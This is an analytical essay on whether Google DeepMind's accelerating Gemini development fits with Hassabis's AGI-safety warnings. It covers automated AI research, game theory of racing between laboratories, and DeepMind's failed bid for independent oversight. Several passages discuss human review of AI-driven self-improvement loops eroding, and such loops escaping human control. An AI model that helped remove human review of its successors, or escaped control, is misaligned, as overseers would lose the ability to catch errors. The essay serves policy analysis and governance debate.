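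Google did not disclose the agents' share of the computing power, which would be more informative than their share of the code. Suppose agents control a tenth of the chips used for experiments and get three times as many useful results from each chip as human researchers do. They would then produce a quarter of all the useful results (0.3 out of 1.2). A sensible manager would give them more chips, and would keep adding chips if they kept doing better. People would do a smaller share of the research each quarter, and the company would have a good commercial reason for each step, without anyone ever having to decide to close the loop.

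Kavukcuoglu promised in the Financial Times that Google would never completely give up human oversight. That rules out a fully closed loop even if Google became able to build one, whereas in January Hassabis had only wondered whether the loop could close without a human in it. But Google could keep the promise with very different amounts of oversight. A person could approve each successor model before training begins, or read every experiment, which would catch many more faults.

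Human review also takes up a larger share of the time as the loop speeds up. Suppose each generation takes 60 days, including two for human review. Dropping the review would save about 3% of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If AI later cuts the other 58 days to two, the review takes up half the time, and a laboratory that dropped it would move twice as fast as one that kept it. The temptation to drop it would then be greatest when a mistake could spread most quickly from one generation to the next. Keeping Kavukcuoglu's promise still caused little delay in November 2026, and the promise will be tested when keeping it means giving up much more speed.

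He said that being at the frontier was "priority zero" and that he was "100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier". He thought that designing its own chips, building its own data centres and putting its models into its own products helped Google stay competitive. Designing its own chips could also help with self-improvement, because Google can use AI to improve the chips as well as its software, which a laboratory that rents its chips cannot do. Google had begun to do this with AlphaEvolve.

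### AGI in two or three years

Hassabis, now outside the daily business, said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He had not lowered his bar for what counts as AGI.

In June 2025 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years, a range that ended in 2035. In May 2026 he said 2030, give or take a year, and his October forecast points to 2028 or 2029. The far end of his range moved about six years closer in sixteen months, though the numbers aren't strictly comparable because he did not always attach a probability. In December 2025 he had thought even five to ten years a short time for building institutions. His new estimate left two or three years, and the standards body, the one institution he had managed to get started, had not yet opened.

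On 25 November, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is roughly what he called AGI in 2023, when he gave it a 50% chance by 2028.

The rise from 50% to 65% understates how much he had changed his mind. Suppose that in October 2023 he had spread his 50% evenly over the 50 months to the end of 2027. By late November 2026, 37 of those months had passed without AGI, leaving 13 of the 50 percentage points, against another 50 for later dates. Without other evidence, his estimate should have fallen to about 21% (13 out of 63). He probably thought AGI was more likely to arrive in the later years than the earlier ones, which would make the fall smaller. Even so, something in those three years must have persuaded him that the remaining problems were being solved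 faster than he had expected, or at least that nothing serious was in the way.

Neither man appears to have repeated the call to slow down when making these forecasts. At Davos in January, Hassabis had wanted development to go a little more slowly than he was predicting. By October it was going faster than he had predicted, so by his own reasoning the case for a slowdown was stronger. Faisal and 羅 don't report Kavukcuoglu asking for a slower pace either.

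One reason may be that Hassabis had already included a coordinated slowdown in his July plan, and thought it more useful to start the standards body than to keep repeating the wish in interviews. If so, the change was unfortunate, because the private version of that body had no clear power to arrange a slowdown.

According to Clark's newsletter, about 1,337 people at the leading Western laboratories, including some Google DeepMind employees, signed a statement on the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to work out the methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

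The request rightly targets automated research inside companies, which Hassabis's essay had mostly left out. The signatories asked only for the means of slowing down to be developed, which is easier for a laboratory's employees to sign than a call to slow down now, and probably easier for a government to accept. Those means would be useful whoever turns out to be right about timing. Companies cannot trust a rival's promise to limit automated research unless someone can tell how much of the rival's research is automated, and working out how to do that could take most of the two or three years that Hassabis now expects.

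On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but Google did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

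## How the warnings fit with Google's pace

How much Google has sped up depends on whether one looks at generations of Gemini, individual models or spending. The table lists the first public release of each numbered generation alongside Alphabet's capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and the chips inside them.

| Generation | First public release | Days since the previous generation | Alphabet's capital spending that year |
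|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1 | 6 December 2023 | – | $32.3 billion |
| Gemini 2 | 11 December 2024 | 371 | $52.5 billion |
| Gemini 3 | 18 November 2025 | 342 | $91.4 billion |
| Gemini 4 | 13 October 2026 | 329 | almost $205 billion (planned) |

Google has released about one Gemini generation a year, and the gap between generations has shrunk by six weeks, or 11%, which is less than talk of an accelerating Gemini suggests. The release dates are only a rough measure of pace, because Google decides which models get a new number, and it released half-steps in between, such as Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in March 2025. The burst of releases in autumn 2026 consisted of four models from a single generation.

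Spending has accelerated much more clearly. It grew by 63% in 2024 and 74% in 2025, and Alphabet planned to more than double it in 2026. Some of this money supports Search, YouTube and the computing that Google rents to other companies, which run in the same data centres as Gemini. Still, Google spends several times as much a year as it did in 2023, and each new generation of Gemini probably improves on the last by more than it would have on the old budget.

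Google would have liked to go faster. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June 2026 launch date, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) traced the laboratory's troubles that summer to problems of this kind. Delays caused by staff exhaustion should not count as caution.

### One laboratory among several

Hassabis gave his own explanation in April 2026, at a public event in London with Sebastian Mallaby, who had just published *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of him. Hassabis said he had a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race. But Google was "only one actor", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories, according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). He wanted more international cooperation on safety but thought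 the current state of world politics made it very hard to get. The following month, at Stanford, he said he would ideally have built AGI in something like CERN, even if it took ten years longer.

The best argument for Hassabis's position is that if he left, someone less worried might run the laboratory. Mallaby considered this in a podcast interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, published as *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*. He thought Hassabis would probably become a professor and the race would carry on without him. Hassabis had told Mallaby that being part of Google's team gave him a seat at the table, so he could speak up for safety when it mattered. Mallaby found this "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance".

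Nobody at Google chose when the race became so intense. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Once consumers had taken to it, Mallaby wrote, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime".

If competition really does force Google to move fast, Google should go about as fast as its rivals make it go, and Hassabis should be working to change the conditions. He has done a good deal to change them. In 2023 he suggested to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that Sunak hold an international discussion on AI safety and invite the Chinese, and Britain held its summit that November. He has since proposed a standards body and got two rivals to work on it.

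Hassabis's remarks about speed fit less well with his warnings. At Davos in January 2026, where he said that slower development would be better, he also recorded an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). He said he was "very proud" of "getting the shipping culture going" at Google, and thought it could reach "even faster velocity" in putting new models into its products. He wanted to instil a culture of "intensity and pace and focus". He does not sound like someone whom rivals were forcing to hurry, though a manager has to encourage his staff, and a person can enjoy a contest that he wishes had never started.

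Google is itself a large part of the conditions it says it has to accept. Microsoft and three other technology companies together planned to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese article about DeepMind's resident philosopher. Alphabet is almost certainly one of the four, in which case its plan makes up nearly a third of the total. Every other laboratory can point to Google as a reason to hurry. Hassabis told Fortune that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had fired "the starting gun for the modern AI era" in 2016, and that OpenAI's founders had watched the match and wanted "a piece of that action".

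### Refusing to go first

A lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose Google and one rival each choose whether to slow down or race. The points in the table are invented, and the same points apply to the rival.

| Google | Rival | Google's points if winning alone is dangerous | Google's points if winning alone pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
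| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Slows | 2 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

Only one number differs between the two columns, the value of racing while the other laboratory slows down.

Where winning alone is dangerous, Google does best by doing what its rival does. If the rival slows, Google gets 3 points for slowing and 2 for racing. If the rival races, Google gets 1 point for racing and none for slowing. Neither laboratory wants to cheat on an agreement, and the only obstacle is that each may doubt that the other will keep it. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

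If there is a benefit to winning alone, Google scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Google and its rival would both break an agreement if they could get away with it. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Hassabis described at Stanford.

Which game the laboratories are playing depends on what they think would happen to the winner. If a hurried self-improvement loop could escape human control, the company that got there first would suffer the disaster too, and beating its rivals would be worth little. If the danger is small, or the company trusts itself to handle it, winning alone is the best result. So anyone who believes Hassabis's warnings about losing control should see something close to an assurance game. He may have chosen the other comparison because he was talking about companies that skip safety tests to sell a product sooner, and such companies get the gain while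 other people bear most of the risk.

Even in an assurance game, slowing down takes a lot of trust. With one rival, Google should slow down if it thinks the probability p that the rival will do the same is above 50%, since only then is 3p larger than 2p + (1 − p). Hassabis counted five or six other leaders. If one laboratory that keeps racing is enough to spoil the agreement, and Google treats the decisions of six rivals as independent, it has to be about 89% sure of each (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5). Rivals who all privately want to slow down could easily fail to reach that level of trust.

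The two games also need different remedies. In an assurance game, it may be enough for an outside body to report truthfully what each laboratory is doing, because no laboratory wants to race against a rival that has slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the body also has to punish cheating, with a penalty larger than the one point a laboratory gains by it. The private standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were setting up in autumn 2026 might be able to do the reporting if the companies let it see their research, but it has no obvious way to punish cheating.

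Two labs that distrust each other will race in both games, so Google's speed by itself is weak evidence about whether Hassabis means what he says. His response when somebody offered him an agreement is better evidence.

In about 2019, an OpenAI executive suggested a pact to Hassabis over dinner in Silicon Valley, according to people familiar with the episode. Whichever of the two labs neared AGI first would tell the other, and they would then join forces so that neither would skimp on safety. Hassabis preferred to go ahead alone.

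He may have had good reasons. The arrangement might have been impossible to enforce, and the younger OpenAI might have gained more from it than DeepMind. But there were far fewer serious competitors than there are now, and no chatbot market. The offer also resembled the joint final stage that he later recommended to the world. His answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that other people's behaviour has always left him no choice. By January 2026, when he supported a pause if every other company joined, he needed many more people to agree.

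### Caution only at the end

Another explanation is that the warnings are about the final steps to AGI, not chatbots. Hassabis usually means those steps when he asks for care, and a company can hurry now without contradicting itself if it plans to be careful at that stage.

There are good reasons for this. A fault in a fairly weak model does limited damage, and millions of users will find it sooner than a laboratory would. Products also pay for science. Hassabis told Fortune that Google needed commercial success to make tools like AlphaFold and give them away, and that more than three million researchers now use the program's database of protein structures. He also expected banks, insurers and health companies to demand guarantees about how an AI system will behave, so the market would reward reliable systems before AGI arrived. If Google had slowed down in 2023, it would have used up its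 patience on models that didn't need it, while chips kept improving and the next developer to hurry could have moved faster.

On this view, Google should slow down as AGI gets closer, or at least have said in advance at what point it would. In mid-2024 Hassabis wanted a joint project for the last few years before AGI, and by his October 2026 estimate those years have begun.

Google is increasing its spending despite the warnings. Alphabet will have spent about $381 billion on capital investment from 2023 to 2026 if it carries out this year's plan, more than half of it in 2026. Companies order data centres long before they use them, and Google could also use the chips for safety research. But it is not obvious why a company that expected to go slowly through the last stage would make its biggest investment just as that stage began, especially since investors will want a return.

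The Frontier Safety Framework is the closest Google has to a written point at which it would slow down. Google says that none of its models has reached the framework's levels for AI research, so by its own account it has kept to its rules. But the rules no longer mention pausing development. A laboratory could reach the final steps and comply with the whole framework without slowing down.

The two stages are also hard to separate if work on products and work on AGI advance each other, as Hassabis said in 2023. If so, each year of hurrying on products brings the final steps closer and leaves governments less time to prepare for them. The explanation fits 2023 and 2024 well enough, when he thought AGI might be a decade away, but it fits late 2026 badly.

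### What the warnings cost

Critics have a simpler explanation, that Google's leaders can easily give warnings without acting on them. A few weeks after Davos, Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* noted Hassabis's conditional support for a pause but found "no signs that companies themselves can or will do this". It called for governments to act instead. The protesters of PauseAI and the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi had already concluded that Google would offer only words unless outsiders put pressure on it.

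The writer Robert Wright had already said the pause was easy to support while nobody expected the other companies to join. The strongest version of the critics' argument is that such a promise also makes the speaker look responsible, so the public and politicians feel safer leaving the technology in his hands. Goldsmith mentioned another benefit when he asked how seriously to take laboratories that say they want regulation. If something goes wrong, they can say they asked for rules and the government failed to provide them.

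The rules may also benefit the companies that ask for them. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wrote that a warning from Anthropic should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American laboratories. The same caution applies to Hassabis's plan, under which the leading laboratories would help write the first tests and America would lead.

If the critics are right, we would expect Google's leaders to issue warnings more readily than they accept limits, and Google to put its own advantage first whenever it conflicts with those warnings. Some of Google's actions fit this. It published its full safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro only after months of public use. In the summer of 2026 it decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks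 fears over AI safety*. People feared that the team would lose its independence and its access to the models. The team could criticise DeepMind more freely from outside, but only if it still saw the work early enough to object.

Mallaby gave Goldsmith an example that may be more damaging. Google releases some open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, although Hassabis thinks that open models can be dangerous for this reason. Google's open models are weaker than its best, but by July 2026 Hassabis was warning about open models that no government could control. Google has a commercial reason to release its open models, since they attract developers, but the race to AGI does not require it, and stopping would hurt Google much less than pausing Gemini.

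Google has sometimes put itself at a disadvantage by being cautious. Before ChatGPT, it had capable language models but did not release them to the public, partly because it feared for its reputation, and this let OpenAI get to market first. It also held back the largest of the first Gemini models for about two months of further safety testing while it was still trying to catch up. Both steps came early, and it is hard to name a later one that set Google back as much.

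In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and offered it only to a restricted list of users, which meant giving up sales. Restricting one model is far easier than pausing research, and Anthropic could go on using Mythos itself. But it acted while competing in the race and without waiting for an agreement, and Google could do the same with a future Gemini.

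Hassabis's private conduct is evidence against the theory that he warns people in order to win their trust. Mallaby told Goldsmith that he learned of Hassabis's advice to Sunak from the prime minister's advisers, and that Hassabis never mentioned it. Mallaby also learned from leaks that Hassabis had spent years trying to get an independent safety board for DeepMind. Hassabis was so unwilling to make this public that his general counsel tried to tell Mallaby he wasn't allowed to publish it. Someone who cared mainly about looking responsible would have wanted people to know. Hassabis's concern also predates any benefit from it. He and Legg got to know each other over a lecture on AI safety before they founded DeepMind in 2010, when hardly any customers or politicians were paying attention.

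Hassabis is probably sincere, but the critics' best point still holds: his worries have done little to slow Google. Working in secret may have made this worse, because outsiders could not support a campaign they knew nothing about or hold Google to terms they had never seen.

### The ethics board and the bid for independence

The secret campaign is also the main evidence for the last explanation, that DeepMind's leaders do not control how fast Google goes.

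When the founders sold DeepMind in 2014, Google agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to let an ethics committee separate from Google's management oversee it. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was the most eager of them to press Google for the committee, according to the *Book review*. But Mallaby told Goldsmith that Google "kind of reneged on the deal".

In 2015 Google reorganised into a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of those companies, as Google's self-driving car business, now called Waymo, soon did. Senior executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, refused. They argued that AI was too important to the whole group, and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, would have only one customer.

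From 2016 to 2019 Hassabis fought for an independent oversight board in what Mallaby calls Project Mario. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away from Google. The effort faded after 2019, and Alphabet ended the talks in 2021.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. According to its British accounts, all of its revenue in the five years to 2024, more than $7.8 billion, came from other parts of Alphabet, and Google put in more than $9.6 billion of capital for running costs. DeepMind also needed Google's chips. The founders could threaten to leave, but they would have had to give up the computers and probably the technology. Google could keep funding DeepMind without ever agreeing to the founders' demands.

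After that, the terms of the sale were abandoned one by one. DeepMind never got its independent board. Huxiu reported that by July 2026 Google had agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

If this explanation is right, DeepMind's leaders can be expected to be cautious wherever they can decide for themselves, and to lose disputes with Alphabet whenever caution threatens its interests. The second prediction fits the record very well. Alphabet got its way on the board, on independence and on military work. On the day in August 2026 that Hassabis gave up running the laboratory, Pichai told staff to accelerate.

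The first half fits less well. Hassabis could turn down money when he wanted to. DeepMind spent years on a project to apply AI to financial trading and held early talks with the investment firm BlackRock about it, and staff were surprised when he did not make it a priority. He also turned down OpenAI's offer of cooperation, although Alphabet might have stopped him from accepting it. Google DeepMind wrote the Frontier Safety Framework, with help from Hassabis and Legg, and later dropped the sentence about putting a model on hold. Lawyers and executives elsewhere in Google may have influenced that decision. But nobody has reported that Hassabis objected, and he was still calling for "even faster velocity" four months later.

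He probably had more freedom to choose what the laboratory worked on than how its work was used, and much less freedom over both after ChatGPT, when Google's main business came to depend on his models. He could let a trading project fade away in 2019, but he could hardly have done that to Gemini in 2026.

In his new position, he has not had to launch anything since August. If his old job held him back, he should be more outspoken now, but so far he does not seem to be. Four months is a short time, though, and as Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair he still works for the company whose pace he would be criticising.

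Mallaby compares Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the Manhattan Project and then found that President Truman did not want his advice on the bomb. Near the end of the book, Hassabis calls his own situation paradoxical. He and Legg predicted in about 2010 that AI would be very powerful by 2030, and they have been central to making that come true. He had also hoped to control the technology and make it safe, but he told Mallaby that this had not worked. The comparison makes Hassabis look a little more helpless than he was, because Oppenheimer worked for a government at war, while Hassabis chose to sell to Google, negotiated the terms and stayed for twelve years after Google broke them.

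Still, if even Hassabis, the laboratory's founder, could not hold Google to a written agreement, the public should not rely on his good intentions. Mallaby, who vouched for Hassabis's values in London in April, has come to the same view. In a September interview, published as Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he called for urgent regulation and thought that Europe would have to follow the United States' lead.

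He had described to Goldsmith a possible international version, modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Governments would track the large clusters of chips that can train powerful models and forbid open-weight releases. Countries that accepted these rules would get access to advanced models and could adapt them to their own languages and needs. China would get American chips in return for giving up its open models. Mallaby thought the United States could impose such rules on nearly everyone except China, because almost every AI company elsewhere depends on American chips, customers or investors.

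Goldsmith doubted that countries could agree on such a treaty in time, or check that everyone was keeping to it. He said that chips, data, models and know-how would all need rules, and that most of them also have harmless uses. Mallaby admitted that the nuclear treaty had been imperfect, but said that giving up would be defeatist. His plan would at least leave the decision to people who can make Google slow down. Hassabis could not do that even when he ran the laboratory, and Kavukcuoglu, who runs it now, answers to Pichai.
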